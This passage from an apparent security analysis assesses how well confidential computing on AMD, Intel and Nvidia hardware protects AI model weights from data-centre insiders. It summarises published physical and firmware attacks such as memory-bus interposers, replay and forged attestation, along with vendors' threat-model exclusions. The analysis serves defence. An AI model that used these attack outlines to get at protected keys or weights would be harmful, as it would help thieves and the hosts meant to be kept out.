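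Intel has also had to repair serious flaws in the software that manages TDX. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) describes a weakness that doesn't depend on the chip maker, the redirection of attested connections.

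Researchers have less evidence about Intel's internal routing. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying it for Fabricked but found this infeasible because the mechanism that checks Intel's configuration is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and a reference version of its start-up code, which helped the researchers find the flaw. The list of AMD attacks is therefore longer partly because outsiders can examine more of AMD's systems.

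Intel's approach could still be safer in this respect. It supplies signed software to support TDX on different motherboards, whereas AMD lets the motherboard maker set many of the routes and then checks the result. Signed software gives a malicious host less freedom to choose the settings, but it protects the VM only if Intel's code and checks are correct. Outside researchers have been able to test Intel's code and checks much less thoroughly than AMD's.

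## Experiments on the memory bus with brief physical access

The voltage glitch worked on AMD server chips up to Zen 3, and nobody appears to have published such a test on a later one. But an on-site insider can also threaten newer machines. Since 2024, researchers have broken protections on current AMD and Intel servers by attacking the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory modules. Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

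The attacks work even though the processor encrypts everything it sends over the bus, because server memory encryption leaves out two protections that would have slowed it down and limited how much memory it could cover.

### What server memory encryption leaves out

When a confidential VM writes to memory, the processor in effect computes

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

where *m* is the data, *a* the physical address, *k* the encryption key and *c* the ciphertext that goes to the memory module. None of these inputs changes with time. If the VM writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, a proposal for certifying which organisation manages a machine, identifies it as a major root cause of the attacks published in 2025.

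Suppose a VM stores either 0 or 1 at some address while the surrounding data stay the same. Someone watching the bus sees one of two ciphertexts. They can't decrypt either, but they can tell when a value repeats. Once they learn which ciphertext stands for 1, they can read every later write to that address. With enough observations, they can build a dictionary from ciphertext to data.

A dictionary works only where few values are possible. A 256-bit key has far too many possible values, so an attacker has to watch the simpler values that a program writes to memory while it uses the key. Weights are also a poor target because the encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. At one byte per weight, each block holds 16 weights and could take 2¹²⁸ different values. Watching the bus is therefore much better suited to stealing the data key than to copying the weights directly.

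The second missing protection is freshness, an assurance that data read from memory are the data most recently written there. An old ciphertext from the same address still decrypts to the old data, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the hypervisor from substituting an old page through the processor, but it does not prevent substitution on the memory bus.

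Adding a counter *n* that rises with every write would solve both problems:

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *n*, *m*).

Identical data would then give a different ciphertext each time, and an old ciphertext would not match the current counter. But the processor has to keep the counters where an attacker can't restore their old values. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, a server with a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters and have to check one on every read.

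SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a single program, called an enclave, rather than a whole VM. According to Sakurai, the consumer version varied its encryption on every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The talk abstract *When Memory Lies* says that later designs loosened their encryption to support larger protected memories. Wilke's dissertation on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP describes deterministic encryption as a trend. Reversing the trend would require a new encryption engine in the processor, and Sakurai considers waiting for one unrealistic.

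### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, made public in December 2024, needed no interposer. Every memory module has a small chip that stores its capacity, which the processor reads at start-up. According to Shen and Qin, the researchers changed this value to twice the module's real capacity. Two addresses then led to the same physical location. The ownership table protected a VM's page at one address, but the attacker could reach the page through the other.

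The BadRAM equipment cost less than $10 and worked on commercial memory modules. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any VM protected by SEV, including SEV-SNP. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) summarize the sales pitch for TEEs in their *BadRAM* slides as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider". An on-site insider who could handle a memory module could have bypassed this protection. Shen and Qin note that some attacks on the memory system require only software.

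AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration when the chip starts. Four of the six BadRAM researchers then built Battering RAM, an interposer that passes such a check by behaving like an ordinary connection during start-up. Afterwards, the attacker flips a switch and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the device costs under €50 and requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

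Battering RAM works on DDR4, the memory that Zen 3 servers and Intel's third-generation Xeon processors use. It affects SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. On SGX, the researchers recorded ciphertext from a trusted enclave, replayed it into one they controlled and recovered the original data.

Their result on SEV-SNP is more important for a model owner. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed it while a malicious VM started. The secure processor accepted the old value and signed a report that identified the malicious VM as the legitimate one. As with Mior, a KMS would then send the data key to the wrong VM. Keysight adds that the attack does not directly apply to Intel TDX or to servers with DDR5, the newer memory in Zen 4 and Zen 5 machines.

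### TEE.fail and DDR5

WireTap, another attack from 2025, only observed traffic on the bus. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed an interposer in a DDR4 server and built a dictionary of the kind described above, which let them break SGX. Their next attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5 in October 2025.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail team used second-hand laboratory instruments and spent less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. That feature restricts only the hypervisor, so it does not stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext directly from the wires.

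The attack is more damaging on Intel's processors because, as Sakurai notes, SGX and TDX use main memory to hold the key that signs attestation reports. According to Shen and Qin, TEE.fail recovered the complete Provisioning Certification Key, the key for which Intel issues each machine's certificate. Anyone with this key can forge reports, and SecurityWeek reported that stolen attestation keys can also help to compromise confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's endorsement key stays inside the secure processor, so on AMD servers the attack threatens the secrets that a VM uses in its own memory, which could include the data key.

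Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack" that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Three minutes is a poor guide to how easily an insider could escape notice, because the interposer needed bulky equipment to record the traffic, and the researchers had to slow the memory down so that the old instruments could keep up. A technician might fit the interposer that quickly, but would then have to leave a laboratory instrument connected to a measurably slower server.

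### DDRop and forged attestation on Intel TDX

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, removed most of these practical difficulties. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that runs at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. The parts cost $159 per system when the team bought enough for ten, excluding assembly and the research needed to design the board. The nine researchers come from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, itself a large host.

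DDR5 sends commands in a format that blocks the redirection used in Battering RAM. DDRop instead makes the memory module discard chosen writes, which leaves the old data in place without alerting the processor. Because there is no freshness check, the processor later reads the old data as current.

On TDX, the team used DDRop against the tables that determine which physical memory a VM can reach. Intel's trusted firmware creates a new table by writing blank entries to it. DDRop dropped those writes, so the table kept entries the attackers had left there. A VM under their control could then reach any physical address in the server. The team reports this step worked every time.

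They used the access in two ways. In one test they switched a victim's VM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy its memory in readable form. They could write to the victim's settings only under the wrong encryption key, which turned the settings into random bits, so each attempt had a 50% chance of switching debugging on. If the attempts are independent, five give a success rate of

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%.

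The attackers then put the original settings back, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

In the other test, the researchers started a malicious VM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that detects when one VM's key has been used to alter another VM's memory. The researchers showed the debugging attack only in the default mode and say cryptographic integrity would prevent such tampering between VMs. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attackers alter only their own VM. A model owner who insists on cryptographic integrity would protect a loader that is already running, but a KMS could still send the data key to a false loader.

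The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers claim DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with an active interposer on DDR5. DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team claims to have forged attestation only for TDX. DDRop is therefore weaker evidence against current AMD servers than TEE.fail is.

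The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware as well as physical access to the machine. One visit is enough to install the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software, so a technician could fit it and a remote administrator could use it weeks later. The researchers also mention access by contractors, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. Adding a board under a memory module normally means switching the server off, so a host that investigates every unexplained shutdown might notice.

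### Comparison with the voltage glitch

The attacks differ most in what the insider still has after removing the equipment.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | Signing key obtained | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Does not depend on memory type | About $42 | Yes, for every firmware version on Zen 3 | Controller on the motherboard |
| BadRAM | Commercial modules | Under $10 | None reported | Altered data in a module; no added board |
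| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | None reported on AMD | Board under a module |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Board, recording equipment and slower memory |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | None reported | Compact board under a module |

The voltage glitch has the longest-lasting result because the secret it extracts never changes. The Intel key that TEE.fail recovers also remains useful after the attacker removes the interposer, but for less time. Sakurai notes that signing keys change with every update to the trusted firmware, so a model owner who requires the newest version can reject the old key. An attacker who still has the machine could repeat the attack, because the update does not change how the memory is encrypted.

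Battering RAM on SEV-SNP and DDRop on TDX produce false attestation reports without revealing a signing key, because the processor itself signs the report after receiving a false measurement. The insider can therefore forge reports only on the machine that contains the board, and only until the board is removed. Removing the board does not recall a data key that has already been released.

That machine can be outside the host's data centre. Sakurai considers an attacker who owns a server, attacks its memory at leisure and presents it to a customer as part of a trusted organisation's fleet. As with an AMD key taken from a chip bought elsewhere, the attack fails if the KMS releases keys only to listed processors.

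Someone who opened the server and examined each memory slot could find any of the interposers. BadRAM is harder to see because the module looks unchanged, although AMD's start-up check should now catch it. A model owner can't inspect the slots or modules remotely. DDRop's forged report is valid and the memory runs at normal speed, so only the host's staff are in a position to find its interposer.

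### Which physical attacks AMD and Intel repair

AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, dated 30 September 2025, describes an aliasing attack by someone with physical access to a motherboard. AMD says it "does not plan to release any mitigations" because its threat model excludes the attack. The bulletin does not use the name Battering RAM, but the date and method fit. In it, AMD thanks six people, including the four people who wrote the Battering RAM paper. The other two, Wilke and Thomas Eisenbarth, had worked on BadRAM.

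AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail four weeks later. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), it acknowledges that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data on a running server, and again places physical attacks out of scope.

AMD released firmware to counter the physical attack on its secure processors that it disclosed in August 2026. It called the updates a "defense-in-depth measure", meaning extra protection beyond what it had promised. After the main server updates, AMD released versions for embedded processors between January and April 2026.

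The bulletin appears to concern separate research from the study of MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, although it credits Muyan Shen, who co-wrote that study. Those two attacks need no physical access, and Shen and Qin first reported MilanLaunchy to AMD in January 2026, after AMD had released firmware to address the physical attack. No published paper seems to describe the physical attack, so outsiders cannot judge what equipment it needs or whether it involves the memory bus.

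Shen and Qin suggest that AMD issues fixes for some memory attacks because they are easier to carry out than fault injection, and because software is sometimes enough to stop them. This fits BadRAM but does not explain why AMD issued no fix for Battering RAM, which is also cheap. A simpler explanation is that AMD fixes what it can fix in firmware. It could add a memory check at start-up and correct the secure processor's code, but it cannot change the kind of memory encryption in existing chips. If so, readers can infer little about how serious an attack is from the label "out of scope".

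Intel has taken the same position on interposers. *TEE.fail* (2025) says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4, while its own attack extends to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Intel confirmed that the newer processors were affected, but said this did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. The DDRop team notified both companies before publication. Under the positions the companies took in 2025, an attack that forges TDX attestation with $159 of parts would also be out of scope.

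## Evidence on the GPUs that hold the weights

An interposer needs a memory slot, and the GPUs that run the largest models don't have one. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips sealed inside the same package as the GPU. While a model is serving users, most of its decrypted weights are in HBM. AMD's secure processor holds no key to HBM, and an attacker who can read the server's main memory can't necessarily read HBM. The experiments on CPUs therefore apply to weights in a GPU only as far as the GPU's protection depends on the CPU.

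Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* promises model owners that "even infrastructure administrators with full system privileges cannot access the data or models". The promise covers a confidential GPU paired with a TEE in the main processor, so it depends on both.

### From the confidential VM to GPU memory

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it in the newer Blackwell generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that either generation needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and recommend SEV-SNP. The weights reach the GPU in four steps:

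1. The confidential VM receives the data key from the KMS and decrypts the weights in its own memory.
2. The VM encrypts them again with a session key that it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read.
3. The GPU copies the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
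4. The GPU's cores use the decrypted weights to answer requests.

| Location | Are the weights in plaintext? | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| Host's storage | No | The data key, held by the KMS |
| Confidential VM | Yes, for software in the VM | The TEE in the main processor |
| Staging buffer | No | The session key |
| GPU memory and cores | Yes | A firewall in the GPU, and its sealed package |

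The firewall blocks the host's requests to read the protected region. Separately, the GPU's memory management unit and the engines that move its data stop computing cores that have used the protected region from accessing unprotected memory.

This arrangement gives real protection against an on-site insider. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had previously reconstructed AI models by watching the connection between processor and GPU. Encrypting the connection makes that much harder. Unlike server memory encryption, each channel also uses a counter that changes after every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that an attacker sends again. These counters add little overhead because the hardware needs only one for each direction of a channel.

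Nvidia also supports a direct encrypted link that doesn't need the staging buffer, but the main processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Nvidia's release notes for August 2025 still listed the buffer for its Blackwell B200. The direct link would make transfers faster but would not by itself change where the weights are first decrypted. If the loader decrypts them in the confidential VM, a failure there could still expose them.

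### How the GPU proves its identity

The GPU has its own signing key and produces its own attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, each GPU derives its attestation key from a secret fixed at manufacture and measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different key. Buhren and Krachenfels had proposed the same principle for AMD's processors after their voltage glitch attack.

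A program called the verifier, which can run inside the confidential VM, checks the GPU. It follows a chain of certificates to Nvidia's root key and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether any of them have been revoked. It then compares the measurements in the report (up to 64) with values Nvidia publishes. If every check passes, the VM can allow programs to use the GPU.

With this arrangement, a remote model owner relies on the VM to check the GPU honestly. The owner could request the GPU's report and check it directly, but would still need to know that the GPU is connected to the VM that sent the report. A draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a combined result for Intel confidential VMs and Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud, which is meant to show that the VM and GPU belong together before a service releases anything to them.

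### A design in which only the accelerator can decrypt

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative that removes the main processor from this chain. The KMS would check a report from the accelerator, the chip that does the AI arithmetic, and release the data key only to that chip. Software on the main processor would pass along encrypted weights that it could not read, and would not need to run in a TEE.

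They call this a single-TEE design. Nvidia's system instead has one TEE in the main processor and another in the accelerator. Gu and colleagues say its GPU protection cannot operate without a confidential VM, which holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU.

If an attacker broke into the main processor using one of the attacks on AMD and Intel processors, they would find only encrypted weights in the single-TEE design, but might find the unencrypted weights or the data key in Nvidia's design.

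### An outside analysis of Nvidia's protection

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, carried out the most detailed outside study of this system. Nvidia publishes few specifications for it, and much of the software is closed. The team therefore added monitoring code to the open parts of Nvidia's drivers, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They used an AMD server with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but gave each VM only one GPU because their setup did not support confidential VMs with more than one.

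They first tested the firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers from the host. Turning on confidential mode cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether those 1,042 positions posed a risk.

They then examined six paths by which data travel between the VM and the GPU.

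| Path | What they found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but the host can read and alter information about the queue |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted, but timing may reveal the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new error occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Most data protected, but some queue information and completion signals exposed |
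| Erasing GPU memory | Commands signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because key components are closed |

The researchers did not report reading any weights. In their conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they conclude that Nvidia's system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The exposed information could help a host infer what the GPU is doing, and in some cases the host might reorder, repeat or suppress commands. The researchers reported the problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the queue information and making the timing less revealing.

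That conclusion is encouraging for a model owner, but the evidence is weakest for the weights. They travel through CUDA, the one path whose protection Gu and colleagues could not confirm. The researchers describe how CUDA would have to encrypt large transfers, but call this reasoned speculation. Nvidia's documentation describes the same encrypted transfer, but outsiders have not been able to check all of it.

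The study's threat model includes a host that replaces GPU firmware, watches the connection or physically removes a GPU. It excludes attackers who open the package to probe its internal connections or the HBM. Gu and colleagues argue that such probing is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Their argument is reasonable, especially when the attacker is an insider who has to avoid notice, but they did not test it. They also did not try a voltage glitch on the GPU, so their experiments don't show whether its security processors would withstand the kind of attack that defeated AMD's.

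### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The TEE.fail attack, which recovered Intel's signing key from DDR5 memory traffic, also made GPU attestation unreliable. Its developers, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, tested it on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in Intel confidential VMs. With the stolen key, they could forge evidence that an ordinary machine was a confidential VM. They then presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own.

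The researchers demonstrated this on two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model. Both ran without any TEE protection but passed Nvidia's attestation, because the GPU report was genuine but described a GPU that was not protecting the work.

The researchers did not report extracting any key from a GPU, and they did not need one. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that confidential VMs are "the trust anchor in Nvidia's GPU confidential computing". A trustworthy VM reports on the GPU it is actually using, but once an attacker can forge the VM's identity, there may be no trustworthy program left to do this.

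Asking for two reports is therefore not always safer for a model owner than asking for one. A KMS could find valid signatures on both the Intel and Nvidia reports and still send the data key to a machine the host can read. The combined result described in the IETF draft should prevent simple mismatches between honest machines. But if the link between the two reports depends on the main processor's signature, someone with the processor's signing key can forge the link too.

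The demonstration used Intel's key, not AMD's, and did not involve an AI company's secret weights. Someone with an AMD endorsement key could make a similar false claim about the VM, but whether a borrowed GPU report would then pass depends on how the customer's software connects that report to the claim about the VM.

### Blackwell and links between GPUs

A model with a terabyte of weights doesn't fit on one GPU. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and

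1,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.5,

so the model needs at least four. These GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

The H100 doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the cost of TEEs. Nvidia's solution for Hopper was to assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. This keeps other customers off the links, but the links remain unencrypted inside a machine that the host owns.

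Blackwell adds encrypted links between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests of them on a server with eight B300s. Two GPUs in one confidential VM exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second in the encrypted mode. Two customers could use separate groups of GPUs at the same time, and each saw only its own. Yin and Wang work for Phala, whose toolkit the TEE.fail team attacked, and used that toolkit in their tests. They measured performance and checked that the features work, but didn't try to break them.

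Yin and Wang's paper identifies a gap that matters when defending against a remote administrator. The host runs Fabric Manager, the Nvidia software that divides the GPUs into groups and sets up the routes between them. A customer can check the confidential VM, each GPU's report and the apparent layout of the connections, but can't verify which version of Fabric Manager the host is running or how it has programmed the switches. The paper does not report an attack that uses this gap, and link encryption should limit what a wrongly routed message reveals. But the host's operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude, still controls part of the system.

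Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100 introduced HBM encryption, but its authors could not yet rent one in confidential mode. Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the B300's memory and that the GPU doesn't encrypt it. They cite a study of the H100 by Gu and colleagues, and say that in their own tests calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed. That speed doesn't rule out encryption, because dedicated hardware can encrypt memory with little delay. If the memory is unencrypted, an insider who managed to probe it inside the package would find the weights in plaintext.

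Another 2026 study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran seven models on eight B200s but "does not audit any security property". Published measurements therefore show that Blackwell can run large models in confidential mode with an acceptable loss of performance, but they provide much less evidence that it can keep a determined host out.

### Leaks between tenants on the same server

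*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to learn about work on an Nvidia GPU. An attacker without administrator rights ran a program on one GPU while a language model ran on another. The two GPUs shared the server's memory controller, so the attacker's memory reads slowed down when the model moved data through main memory.

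The team used these delays to estimate the length of each answer, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and actual lengths. They could also often tell when a model had refused a request, because some models give shorter answers when they refuse. The tests included Blackwell workstation and server cards and models with up to 14 billion parameters. They separated tenants by process, container or user account, which is much weaker isolation than a confidential VM. The attack worked only when the model sent data to main memory continuously, and it failed against a common production system that sent data in bursts.

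*PAGE404* (2026) studied the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU. Nvidia lets a host divide one GPU into partitions for different customers. From one partition, the researchers identified with 94% accuracy which of ten programs was running in another. Two cooperating programs could also pass secret messages between partitions at up to 15,500 bits per second, with an error rate of about 5%. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take less than 0.02 seconds, while sending a terabyte of weights would take about 16 years. Such a channel matters to a model owner only if an insider has already placed code beside the weights or the key, which is another reason to audit the loader.

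These studies recover information about users and workloads, but not weights. A model owner can avoid sharing a GPU with other customers, and may rent the whole server, but must still share it with the host.

### Nvidia's next generation

Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 system in January 2026. It combines 72 GPUs and 36 Nvidia CPUs in one rack and encrypts every connection between them, according to VentureBeat. If the encryption works as described, a technician should find it harder to learn anything by monitoring the signals on a cable or circuit board. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the system runs at close to its normal speed with this protection.

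By mid-2026 Rubin was in production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. The list doesn't show which customers have turned on the protection, or whether it covers the older GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1.

The Rubin announcement does not fully support VentureBeat's claim that security leaders can now verify their providers cryptographically instead of relying on contracts. Encrypted connections do not prove that the signing keys are safe or that the software at each end is sound, and outside researchers do not yet appear to have published attacks or security tests on Rubin.

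### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Nvidia's design covers only some of the chips that hold frontier models. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Jang notes that each kind has a different security architecture. Evidence about an H100 is therefore of little use for judging the others.

Google's Private AI Compute, a service that runs AI features for phones in Google's data centres, uses AMD-based TEEs for CPU work. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". This is consistent with Jang's statement that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, because Google claims similar properties without calling the platform a TEE.

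The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute service between April and September 2025. It started with the overall architecture and then examined selected components (NCC Group, *Google Private AI Compute Review*, 2025), including a library for encrypted connections and a relay that hides users' network addresses (InfoQ, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found that timing in the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions, and Google considered the risk low.

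The review is useful evidence about user privacy, but not about whether a host could steal a customer's weights from a TPU. Google owns both the models and the machines in this service, so it has no outside host to hide its weights from. A company that rents TPUs from Google would need separate evidence that Google's staff cannot read the chips' memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a chip without its own confidential-computing features can be attached to a TEE on the main processor. The main processor then matters at least as much as it does with Nvidia's GPUs. Establishing how well weights are protected on Trainium would require evidence from Amazon's own design and from tests of that chip.

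The table summarises the public outside work on accelerators.

| Accelerator | Outside work | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Gu and colleagues | Firewall, attestation and data paths in confidential mode |
| Nvidia GH200 | *PAGE404* | Leaks between partitions |
| Nvidia RTX PRO Blackwell cards | Song and colleagues | Leaks between ordinary tenants |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Yin and Wang; *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Speed; for the B300, also working features and gaps in attestation |
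| Google TPU | NCC Group | Architecture and selected components of one service |

The security firm Census Labs also tested attestation for H100s and Intel confidential VMs on Google Cloud. The core steps worked as expected, but a test of normal operation doesn't show whether an attacker could forge the evidence.

### When the confidential VM fails

If the confidential VM handles the weights or their key, an attacker who breaks the VM may not need to attack the GPU. An insider who gets the data key through forged evidence can decrypt the weights on another computer, where the GPU's firewall has no effect.

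Better protection of signing keys would not be enough. TEE.fail also describes an attack that used no stolen attestation key. It recovered a private key directly from an Intel SGX enclave running a blockchain service, then used that key to obtain the master key for the whole network. A data key that a processor uses in its own protected memory could be exposed in a similar way, depending on how the software handles it.

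A loader can reduce the risk by erasing the data key and its own copy of the weights once the weights are on the GPU. An attacker who only reads the VM's memory afterwards would find less to steal. But the VM still controls the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

Releasing the key only to the accelerator would make the security of the weights depend on the accelerator's signing key and firmware instead of on the main processor. Outside researchers have tested the accelerator's signing key and firmware much less than AMD's.

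## What suppliers guarantee and what recorded insider cases show

Outside researchers have tested AI accelerators so little that a model owner who rents them depends heavily on suppliers' promises. Chip makers publish threat models but describe the same products more loosely in their marketing. Hosts make commitments about their staff, and AI companies state which thieves they are prepared for. These statements often differ in which insiders they cover.

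### Attacks the chip makers exclude

AMD and Intel both design their confidential VMs to withstand a malicious hypervisor, so their threat models cover a remote administrator. Both threat models exclude interposers. Nvidia's GPU protection requires one of these confidential VMs, so the processor maker's exclusions also apply to a model owner who uses it.

AMD's threat model covers the remote administrator but excludes some side-channel methods that this person could use. SNPeek, an open-source toolkit, records indirect signals from confidential VMs on production servers and estimates how much they reveal. Its developers assumed a malicious hypervisor. In February 2026 AMD answered customers' questions about the toolkit. AMD's response, *SNPeek* (2026), classes all the techniques as known, documented and out of scope.

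Zen 5 processors address some of these leaks with ciphertext hiding and with limits on what the hypervisor can learn from performance counters. For the rest, AMD recommends that developers use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret they process.

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, uses an example from cryptography to show how a processor's power use can reveal a secret. A simple program reads a secret number one bit at a time, doubling for each 0 and both doubling and adding for each 1. Someone who measures the processor's power use can tell the two apart and recover the number. The programmer can remove the difference by inserting a dummy addition for each 0. The consortium says chip makers, software suppliers and application developers share responsibility for such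 precautions.

The survey *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) likewise lists architectural side channels as out of scope for both Intel TDX and AMD SEV. Its table lists both as protected against memory aliasing, the technique that BadRAM used to break SEV-SNP. A design that defends against an attack by the hypervisor can still fail when someone alters the memory module.

### Marketing to customers

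NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* is less specific about attackers. It guarantees that customers' sensitive data are never exposed to the model provider, the infrastructure operator or "any privileged insider". It separately promises model owners "cryptographic assurance" that their weights are protected on infrastructure they do not own. Neither promise distinguishes a remote administrator from a technician with an interposer.

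The same page describes attestation as proof that the hardware is "genuine and unmodified" before any data are decrypted. In the DDRop experiment, Intel's firmware issued a valid report on a server that contained an interposer, so attestation does not always prove this for the processor half of the system.

According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), many companies that use TEEs make public claims about them that are wrong, misleading or unclear. All three chip makers also promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told the outlet that customers struggle to know what they are buying, and that people who run such systems on their own premises may not realise that physical attacks are out of scope.

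ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more careful. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes the technology as a shield against "direct inspection by the administrator" and a significant extra layer of defence, but notes that it lacks security certifications. ANSSI says that using it correctly may make attacks from the host more complex. The published experiments support this claim much better than they support a guarantee against every privileged insider.

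### Making an attack unprofitable

The Confidential Computing Consortium does not promise absolute security either. It says it aims to reduce the host's access to a TEE until breaking in is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". It acknowledges that states and some academic institutions may judge viability differently.

Its list of attacks is nevertheless broader than the chip makers' in one important respect.

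| Attack | Consortium's analysis | AMD and Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor | In scope | In scope |
| Monitoring the memory bus | In scope, as a basic physical attack | Out of scope when it uses an interposer |
| Replaying old data | Varies between vendors | Out of scope when it uses an interposer |
| Long-term, invasive attacks on the chip | Out of scope | Out of scope |

TEE.fail recorded traffic on the memory bus. It is therefore the kind of attack that confidential computing should address under the consortium's 2022 definition, but the companies whose processors it compromised exclude it from their threat models.

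Whether an attack is economically viable depends on the value of what it protects. If the stolen weights are worth *V* to a thief, the attack costs *C*, it succeeds with probability *p*, and the thief is caught with probability *q* and then loses *L*, a thief who cares only about money will go ahead when

*pV* > *C* + *qL*.

Confidential computing raises *C* and lowers *p*. The parts for the published physical attacks cost between $10 and $1,000, which is very little compared with the sums involved in frontier AI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1. That rent is not a price for the weights, but it indicates the size of the business they support. Even if expertise and preparation cost a thief $10 million, that would be less than 1% of one month's rent. For an asset like this, the cost of the attack deters few organisations, and security depends mainly on whether the attack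 works and whether anyone notices it.

Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, applied similar reasoning to a host that competes with its customer. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stealing Anthropic's weights would make this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected gain is

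0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of Microsoft's market value.

The theft would then pay if being caught cost the company less than 30% of its value, because 0.10 × 30% = 3%.

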